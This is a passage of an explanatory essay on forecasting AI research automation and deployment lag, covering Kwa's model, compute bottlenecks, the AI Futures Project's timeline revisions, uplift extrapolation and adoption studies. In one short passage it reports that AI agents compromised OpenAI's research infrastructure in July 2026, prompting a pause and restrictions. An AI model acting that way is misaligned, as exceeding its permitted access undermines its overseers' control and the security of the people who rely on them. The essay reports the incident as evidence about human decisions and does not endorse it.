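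The result changes with an exponent of 0.55, which Greenblatt uses and Kwa adopted in July to convert researcher uplift into faster research. Raising labour's share to 55% in the February model brings the date forward by only about four months. With that share, people would delay the date by two years if they held back every gain from automation.

Recent evidence supports a higher share. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's progress using internal data and interviews. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If AI made research 1.8x as fast, researchers would have to work about 2.9x as fast with an exponent of 0.55, which is close to other estimates for 2026, and 16x as fast with an exponent of 0.21.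 The evidence is not decisive, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3x or 3x.

### Could the last tasks hold out?

Kwa's curve implies that once AI does most of the research, each further gain in capability automates the same fraction of the remaining work. In the midpoint calculation, going from 95% to 99% automation therefore takes nearly three of the seven years. If those last tasks needed twice as many OOMs as the curve implies, the date would be about three years later.

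The work still left to people appears to differ in kind from the work agents already do. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. When the company classified what its agents were producing in August 2026, high-level planning was a minimal fraction. Over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

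Jones notes that new research tools may also create new tasks for people, and that laboratories add checks where one mistake can ruin a project. He thinks AI that can verify its own work may be critical to reducing the need for costly human checking. But some human support work is already disappearing. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has ended them so it can work on other improvements.

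Approval is different, because an organisation may reserve it for people even when AI could do it well. No increase in effective compute would automate such a task, so the third equation does not apply to it. Suppose people permanently keep 3% of research tasks. Automation then never reaches 99%, so Kwa's milestone never arrives. The labour speed-up still rises to 33x, compared with 100x at 99% automation. With α at 0.21, that difference lowers research output by only about a fifth, so a forecaster could be wrong about the milestone by decades and still be nearly right about the pace of research.

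That comparison assumes, as Kwa does, that people can move to whatever work remains. At 99% automation, each remaining task would have a hundred times as much labour as before. A hundred engineers could split a large backlog of code review, but they could not make one decision about scaling a model a hundred times faster. The exponent α allows for diminishing returns, but it applies the same discount to every kind of task. If the last tasks are mostly decisions by a few senior people, research will go more slowly than the equation predicts.

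OpenAI had to make such decisions in July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened security. In August it further restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power used for that kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A human decision can therefore greatly delay a particular model while much of the research continues on others.

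### Labour and experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa assumes that a given percentage increase in labour always has the same percentage effect on research output, however scarce compute becomes. If the need to run experiments limits research more than this assumption allows, faster researchers will mostly accumulate untested ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and examined how the companies' compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops progress however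 much labour there is. Kwa's assumption corresponds to a σ of 1.

Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. Counting compute in raw operations gave a σ of 2.58. Counting how many experiments near the scale of the largest models a company could afford gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, but these experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast.

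The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Laboratories can also learn a good deal from small experiments, so the strictest version is hard to accept as it stands.

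Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine several possible bottlenecks, including labour, experiments and data, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the increase since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, though it has been rising. In a note on the work, METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and does not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

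In Kwa's model, a strict limit on experiments would delay automation far more than any human slowdown considered so far. Suppose the cost of frontier experiments rose as fast as laboratories' budgets, so that research output stayed at its January 2026 level. In the midpoint calculation, larger training runs and the remaining software gains would still raise the automated share to about 93% by early 2033, but it would not reach 99% until about 2040, a seven-year delay that would not be caused by people.

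## The AI Futures Project: modelled delay and adjustments by judgement

The AI Futures Project, whose model Kwa simplified, has revised its forecasting method several times since April 2025. The group's forecasters build some human delay into their models by estimating how much AI speeds up research, then adjust the resulting dates by judgement. They usually explain these adjustments, mostly with reasons that have little to do with people.

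### Human years and AI speed-ups

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The dates come from two supporting forecasts. Both start with how long progress would take at a mostly human pace, then shorten that time to account for AI's help.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI system that matches the company's best engineer on any coding task in AI research, works 30 times as fast, and needs so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its total. In one of their methods, they start from RE-Bench, a set of objectively scored AI research tasks, and consider what an AI that had mastered those tasks would still be unable to do at work.

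The AI Futures Project measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Eli Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 6 for working without outside feedback, 3 for large codebases, about 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for unidentified gaps. With two smaller gaps, these add up to about three and a half years. The estimates from FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters, add up to more than six years.

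Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation shortened these times as AI began to help, then added time for other slowdowns such as adoption lag. They expected agents that had mastered RE-Bench to need substantial supervision. Such agents might make researchers 50% more productive, which would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 15% because experiments also need computing power.

For the period after the superhuman coder, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long each step would take a fixed number of human researchers with fixed computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of each step.

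| Step | People only | Speed-up, start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5x to 25x | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 1.9 months |

The last column shows a separate calculation that uses the median inputs and assumes the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each year of human work completed. It gives a total of about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation, which uses wide ranges for the inputs, gives a median of about a year.

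Without AI, the three steps would take 118 years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, points out that the short takeoff therefore depends on the speed-ups. If all of them were half as large, the steps would take twenty months instead of ten. If people permanently did a fifth of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 5x, and the steps would take almost 24 years.

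Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this kind of bottleneck in their estimate for the superhuman coder. They thought it would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law, making coding 100 times as fast makes research 5 times as fast only if coding previously took up about 81% of research time. The actual share could be smaller, because they also expected some gain from shifting resources between projects more flexibly.

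The later milestones leave no such work for people. A superhuman AI researcher must do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any task that would otherwise hold up the rest. Anyone who expects one hard-to-automate task to delay research should therefore expect this milestone to come later, not a smaller speed-up afterwards. But the definition still allows for delay if a company requires human approval for work that AI does well.

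### The five-year revision

In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with a single model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), which has a weaker efficiency requirement than the superhuman coder.

In the new model, programmers and AI share the coding tasks, with a ρ of −2, so extra AI output makes up only slightly for scarce human output. The model then takes roughly the square root of the combined labour, because a hundred programmers working in parallel do not finish a project a hundred times as fast as one. The group's median estimate for early 2026 was that AI was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which gives a coding speed-up of about 1.3x. Coding is only one part of research, and with Lifland's settings the speed-up for software research as a whole was 1.1x.

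People also choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill the group calls research taste. In the model, AI replaces researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average taste of everyone who remains. Kwa doubted that the model should use an average, because a few of the best researchers can set the direction for a whole laboratory. If he is right, replacing weaker researchers would improve a laboratory's decisions less than the model implies, and its leaders' judgement would matter for longer.

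With median inputs, one of the *AI 2027* methods gives January 2027 as the arrival date of a superhuman coder, while the December model gives December 2031. The group divided the difference of almost five years among four changes.

| Change | Added delay | Does it concern people? |
|---|---|---|
| Less effect from early automation | About 2 years | Partly |
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year | Mostly not |
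| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year | Partly, through hiring |
| Limited compute for experiments | About 1 year | No |

The largest change combines two corrections. The older model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast. It left out diminishing returns to research, which would weaken the effect of a constant speed-up even if people worked perfectly with AI.

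The other correction lowered the estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. About half of the correction fixed a programming error. Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which AI makes progress 1.1x as fast today and 8.5x as fast once a superhuman coder exists. They intended the speed-up halfway between the two to be 1.87x, but their code produced 3.06x. They estimate that the error made their median about nine months too early. The rest of the correction came from replacing an interpolation method that overestimated how much early AI would help.

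Human work could therefore explain at most three of the five years, and probably much less, since both of the "partly" rows include other causes. The group also attributed the change in its forecast more to better modelling than to new evidence. The four changes would be a better guide to the size of a human-slowdown adjustment if they had come from studies of slow review or poor teamwork.

### Adding time for unknown errors

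In April 2025, Lifland had already set his forecast later than his model's. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030 in case the model contained mistakes he had not found. Later corrections to the model convinced him this had been a good decision.

In December 2025 he moved the model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reason was again unknown limitations and mistakes, though he adjusted less for them this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought training data might become a bottleneck, since the model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

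Neither reason is specifically about human delay, but an allowance for unknown problems might already cover some of it. A forecaster who starts with Lifland's estimate of mid-2032 and adds a year for slow code review could be counting part of that year twice. Starting from the model's estimate of late 2030 avoids this but leaves out his allowance for everything else.

Kokotajlo set his dates one year later than the model's, moving the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030. He wanted to err on the side of caution and was nervous about relying on METR's time-horizon trend. He suspected that its rapid growth since 2024 came partly from a large expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that companies could not continue at the same pace. Intuitively, though, he found it hard to believe that an Automated Coder was more than five years off. He also widened the range, giving a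 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

Lifland's adjustment changed direction for later milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median for an Automated Coder as about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for TED-AI, which matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as about 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it left out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy. Applying his Automated Coder adjustment to TED-AI as a general allowance for delay would therefore give a date about three years later than his own forecast.

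One earlier revision does seem to reflect evidence about people working with AI. In July 2025, Lifland moved his TED-AI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift". The latter probably refers to METR's trial in which AI slowed experienced developers, but he did not say how much of the two-year shift came from it.

### The dispute over the time-horizon trend

The December model estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend. The forecasters have to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, and whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier or harder than the one before.

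Lifland's reasoning in *Timelines Forecast* shows how human work can affect the first choice. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 6 months on real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives, but he required 10 years on an extended version of METR's tests, timed METR's way. The second figure is 20 times the first, or 4.3 doublings. At the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, those doublings would add about 19 months, slightly more than his later adjustment by judgement. A reader of the December model defended its similarly long requirement as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding experienced staff bring to a job.

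The choice of how long later doublings take can matter even more. Going from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 to one of 10 working years takes about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take just over six years, until spring 2031. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would take about three years, until spring 2028. At that rate, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months. These figures leave out any speed-up of research by AI.

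Kwa objected to this sensitivity in his METR note. Changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, especially for tasks lasting years. For example, it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the same amount of feedback from a manager. He expected even rough estimates of uplift to narrow the range more.

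The group was initially sceptical because there was little evidence about current uplift or its trend. Kwa replied that even rough guesses could rule out some late dates. For example, if AI had automated 37.5% of the work by the start of 2026 and no more than 20% a year earlier, and automation continued along the same curve, an Automated Coder should arrive before about 2045. After further discussion, both sides agreed that uplift might plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026.

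In the meantime, new time-horizon results moved the forecasts by as much as the adjustments by judgement had. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

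### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on the coding uplift of programmers at leading companies. In the update, the project acknowledged the weaknesses Kwa had identified, namely that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and that forecasters disagree strongly about the shape of the trend.

The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the gain from AI. The waiting time is

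months = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x. The gain (uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That would put an Automated Coder in spring 2028.

The next table applies the formula to other starting points and doubling times, all with a requirement of 20x. The results are separate calculations, not the group's forecasts.

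| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 71 months |
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 53 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |

The lower starting points come from METR's second trial, which probably underestimated uplift, and the 4x one comes from Anthropic's staff survey. If code review and other human work reduce today's uplift from 2x to 1.5x, halving the gain over 1x, the date moves back by exactly one doubling time. Starting at 1.2x instead of 2x adds almost a year. A doubling time of eight months instead of five adds slightly more than that.

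The requirement matters less, because using the full model's median of 32x instead of 20x adds only three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose 20x because AI can complete coding tasks even when it is less efficient at them than people, which the full model does not take into account.

A five-month doubling time is also near the optimistic end of Kwa's February assumptions. Under Amdahl's law, uplift minus 1 equals the automated share of the work divided by the human share. In Kwa's equations, this ratio grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. At his growth rates for early 2026, the ratio doubles about every nine months if automation proceeds at the middle of his range, and roughly every five months only at the fastest end.

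### How well supported is the doubling time?

The main evidence for rapid doubling comes from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Because Claude Mythos Preview was more capable than Anthropic's long-term trend would predict, the group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

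He accepted that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this affects the trend only if the bias has been growing. That is right if people exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time, but the two surveys asked different groups. The 1.25x figure is the median among staff Anthropic selected because they were among the top 30 users of its coding tool, Claude Code. The 4x figure is a geometric mean from a later, larger survey. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from differences in who answered and how Anthropic summarised the responses.

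METR's survey suggests slower growth. The gain respondents reported in the value of their work doubled about every seven months in the year to March 2026, and their forecast for the following year implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Respondents estimated the value of all their work rather than their coding speed, so their figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. But a growing gap between the two sets of figures would suggest that work other than coding was becoming a tighter bottleneck.

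Measured uplift already accounts for the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and correcting, so a forecaster who extrapolates it should not subtract that time again. But the method assumes that these delays shrink quickly enough for the trend to continue. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, questioned this assumption because he thought the reliability of AI's judgement and its alignment with what people want could become the limit on uplift. Shortcomings in both have already held uplift down, and they could hold it down more in future if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill.

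A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that multiplying programmers' output still gives zero if there are no programmers. A company could have a 20x uplift and still need one person to notice when the AI had misunderstood a task. The full model addresses this by estimating when AI can do the whole range of coding tasks alone, instead of defining an Automated Coder by a 20x uplift. But it bases that estimate on the growth of uplift among people working with AI, so the objection still applies to the evidence.

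The group also kept the time-horizon method and added one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, since the same forecasters chose the inputs for every method. They tried to choose these inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The group acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

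In August, the group corrected a form of double counting. It had assumed that AI research was still progressing at roughly the pace people would achieve alone. But as AI began to contribute, the observed trend already included part of its help, and the model then added that help again, which made the forecast too early.

### Stretching the *AI 2027* calendar

The forecasters have also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and adjusted its dates to match the observed pace. Their formula places an Automated Coder at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 21 months after publication:

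new date = April 2025 + 21 months ÷ observed pace

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which gives a date of December 2027. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on how it combined the measures. At 75%, the wait is 28 months and ends around August 2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which gives a date of early 2028, closer to the results of the other methods.

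This calculation includes every delay that affected the measures, whether from people, chips or unexpectedly hard research, so it cannot show which of them mattered. It also stretches the remaining time by the same proportion, which suits a constant loss of speed better than a fixed delay. For example, if a two-month security review were the only reason for falling behind, future dates should move by only two months.

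The measured pace also depends on which predictions are compared. The group's largest error was in its prediction of public attention to AI, which is a poor measure of how quickly AI is improving. Leaving it out would raise the measured pace and make the forecast date earlier. The measured pace was lowest for AI's effect on software research, but some of that apparent slowness came from a mistaken starting point, because the group had since lowered its estimate of the effect at the start of the scenario. Between April and August the group also removed older predictions from the comparison, so the rise from 65% to about 75% does not necessarily mean that progress accelerated.

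Kokotajlo gave the pace method little weight, setting his date for an Automated Coder one month before the model's to account for it. Eight months earlier, he had set his date a year after the model's.

### Halstead's floor and ceilings

Halstead made his first forecast for the August update and thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. The 2035 adjustment almost doubles the chance that companies will still need human programmers then.

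He had reasons to expect later dates, including unknown problems and his concern that reliability and alignment might hold back uplift. He also had reasons to expect earlier dates. Preliminary tests suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected more investment in computing power than the model assumed.

Halstead added an explicit delay between an Automated Coder and TED-AI by requiring takeoff to last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. He wanted to allow for unknown serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that have to happen one after another and that a simplified model might miss. As an example, the update mentions that the group had only recently included the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms. Approval by a manager or regulator could also be a serial step, but Halstead did not describe his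 allowance as specifically for human delays.

The floor would add only one and a half months to the mean takeoff length, even if every simulated takeoff were instantaneous. If 20% of takeoffs would otherwise last less than six months, the floor would reduce that share to 15%. It would not change any takeoff that already lasted longer than six months.

Halstead also limited long takeoffs, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip research and production. Each simulation has an equal chance of a two-year limit, a five-year limit, a ten-year limit or no limit. Before any reweighting to match his Automated Coder forecast, these limits would halve the share of takeoffs longer than five years and cut the share longer than ten years by three-quarters. His adjustments lengthen some very short takeoffs by a few months and shorten some long ones by many years.

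### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The August update also clarified what the forecast dates assume. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown. The group's later supplementary notes on its adjustments implied that the forecasts did allow for non-technical delays. But the forecasters had not thought much about such delays, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They edited the notes, and their forecasts now apply only if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

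This condition excludes regulation and deliberate pauses, but some human delay remains because programmers still have to check code and researchers still have to choose experiments until AI can do so. The boundary is less clear when a company chooses to be careful. A review that finds necessary corrections is part of making the system work, whereas a two-week pause to strengthen security, like OpenAI's in July 2026, might count as either necessary work or a deliberate pause. The observed pace of progress also reflects any pauses that companies have already taken, so a forecast that uses this pace while assuming no pauses still includes their effect.

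The AI Futures Project considers the conditional forecast more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. One reader wanted another group to publish matching forecasts of policy. The August forecasts appear to be the project's latest, so anyone who wants an actual date has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown separately. If a forecaster accepts Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 but sees a 25% chance that governments or companies will delay development past that date, the overall chance falls to 45%, and the median moves from before January 2030 to after it.

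## From capable AI to changed organisations: estimating deployment lag

An Automated Coder could write all of an AI company's software while most other organisations still worked much as they do now. Forecasters dating AI's economic effects have to allow for this deployment lag, which Davidson's dates leave out. Because nobody can measure the lag in advance, they estimate it from expert surveys, economic models, the history of earlier technologies and data on current AI use. Their estimates range from about a year to several decades.

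### The 69-year gap

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

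Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both dates are estimates of when machines will be capable, and the 69 years between them do not show how long researchers expected organisations to take to put those machines to work. The two dates should also be close together, because a machine that can do every task can do every job that consists of those tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may have thought about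 physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Others may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Only this last explanation would mean that the gap includes any deployment lag.

The date also changes easily with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. On the task question, the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The gap between tasks and occupations also shrank from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023, and expectations about how organisations adopt technology are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. At the 10% probability level, the gap is only ten years, from 2027 to 2037. A forecaster who added 69 years to a compute-based date would be adding an unexplained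 difference between two capability forecasts.

### What newer surveys add

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run a regular panel on AI since June 2025. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's April and May 2026 answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI). For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

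The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Allowing for the other 20% moves the overall median to the late 2050s. The definition of AGI does not require adoption, so deployment lag would come after these dates. It does include another human delay, because AGI counts as arriving only when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

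In an earlier report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030.

Economists appear to expect much longer lags. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 leading economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. If this happened, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast for 2050.

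Growth of 3.5% is far below the 30% or so that Epoch AI's economic test for TAI requires, and even the top of these economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 is 7%. In effect, they put more than twenty years between the capability and the transformation. Some cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips as well as slow adoption, so this gap is not purely an estimate of deployment lag.

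Surveys may also overstate the delay. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) had expected even slower progress. Those errors mainly concern what AI can do. Revenue bears more on adoption, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that people who made forecasts for 2025 underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, though they were about right on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.

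Revenue is a rough measure of adoption, so customers seem to have taken up AI faster than these forecasters expected given its abilities. However, one year of sales is weak evidence, and an organisation can spend a lot on AI long before changing how it works.

### Frictions in Epoch's GATE model

Forecasters can use economic models to study the effects of a delay, even if the models cannot predict its length. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in chips and research produces effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Friction at any point in this loop slows the steps that follow.

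One friction in GATE is the adjustment cost investors face when they expand computing equipment or other capital quickly. A company that doubles its data centres in a year has to outbid others for builders and equipment, so it pays more than a company that spreads the work over five years. Higher adjustment costs make gradual investment more attractive, which delays automation and growth. Most of this delay comes from construction and manufacturing, like the wait for new chip factories, so it does not belong in a human-slowdown adjustment.

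Assumptions about displaced workers belong in an estimate of deployment lag. Epoch AI considers two extreme cases. In one, people whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks, and in the other they leave the labour force for good.

Davidson's formula for partial automation shows roughly how much the assumption about displaced workers can matter. With half of all tasks automated, unlimited AI labour and his ρ of −0.5, output rises eightfold if the displaced workers all move to other tasks, but only fourfold if they stop working. With no substitution between tasks, output doubles if they move and doesn't change if they stop working. At 90% automation, output is ten times smaller if they stop working than if they move. These are not GATE's results, which also depend on capital and investment, but the direction is the same. Poor reallocation would also delay later automation,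 because lower output leaves less to invest in AI. Real labour markets lie between the two cases, because most displaced workers eventually find other work.

An optional setting makes investors unsure how much compute will be needed for automation. They update their beliefs as they see what AI can do, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to slow investment and automation compared with perfect foresight.

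GATE still leaves out much of what people usually mean by deployment lag. Its automation module converts compute directly into automated tasks, and a single benevolent planner makes the investment decisions for the whole economy. The model therefore omits delays such as managers postponing projects or regulators taking two years to approve them. A forecaster who expects such delays has to add them to the model's dates.

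### A separate number for adoption

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, give adoption its own parameter. They call it the diffusion share, the fraction of the work AI can affect for which people actually use it:

share of all work done with AI = share of work AI can affect × diffusion share

The paper estimates the first share at 14% and the second at 10% for mid-2026, so people would be doing 1.4% of all work with AI. It then assumes three S-shaped paths for diffusion. The paper stops at 2030, but the last three columns of the table extend the same curves.

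| Scenario | Diffusion at start of 2030 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | End of 2035 | Mid-2045 | 19 |
| Substantial | 40% | Late 2030 | Early 2035 | 9 |
| Extreme | 60% | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 | 6 |

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all work by 2030 and people use it for 60% of that, so they do 30% of all work with AI. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI. If AI were equally capable but diffusion followed the modest path, people would do only 10% of all work with AI, and the direct gain in productivity would be about a third as large. Diffusion would not reach 60% until late 2037, almost eight years later.

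AI's effect on output depends on the share of work it can affect multiplied by the share of that work people use it for, so output figures alone cannot separate the two. If AI can affect 60% of work and people use it for 20% of that, output is the same as if it can affect 30% and people use it for 40% of that. Disappointing growth could therefore mean either that AI is less capable than it seems or that organisations are slow to adopt it, and a forecaster would need other evidence to tell which.

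Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the table does not show how long they think deployment will take. They chose diffusion paths slower than the recent spread of language models, partly because earlier technologies took much longer to spread. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent thought that in 2030 people would use AI at work for 40% of the tasks it could do. The middle half of the answers ran from 22% to 61%, almost exactly the range of the three scenarios.

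The model also includes slow job changes, but these do not slow AI's diffusion, which is an input. In the extreme scenario, people who lose office jobs struggle to move into other occupations, and unemployment among workers from cognitive occupations reaches 17.9%, which reduces output. GDP still grows by about 15% in the year to 2030, roughly half of what Epoch AI's test for TAI requires. The model leaves out robots and most of the feedback from faster research to further automation, so it cannot be used to estimate how slow adoption would affect the date of the capability itself.

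### The historical case for slow diffusion

In steam-powered factories, a central engine turned long shafts, and owners placed their machines along them. Many of the first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a large motor, kept the shafts and gained little. Productivity rose much more when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In the United States, about forty years passed between the first power stations in the 1880s and the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey pointed out that cars and personal computers also took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use.

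The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with those methods and getting people to use them. Fast progress in methods does not guarantee fast adoption, which depends on how quickly people, organisations and institutions can change. The need for safety slows adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

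Part of the delay in electrifying factories has no close equivalent for AI. Factory owners had good reason to wait until old buildings and machines wore out, whereas an office can use a new AI model through the computers it already has. Unlike electric motors, AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as converting records, connecting databases and writing instructions for staff.

AI shortens its own deployment most where the obstacles are technical and least where people have to agree, accept responsibility or learn to trust it. Suppose an insurer needs two years to let AI handle its claims: 18 months for technical work and six for regulatory approval. If AI makes the technical work five times as fast, the project takes under ten months. If the technical work takes only six months and approval takes 18, the same speedup cuts the project from 24 months to about 19.

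Davidson argues that AI companies can use their own systems internally, which could happen even if other organisations adopt AI slowly. The argument supports a small slowdown adjustment to forecasts of capable AI, as long as customers or investors keep paying for larger training runs, but it does not support an equally small adjustment to forecasts of economic transformation.

### How three forecasters interpret the same delay

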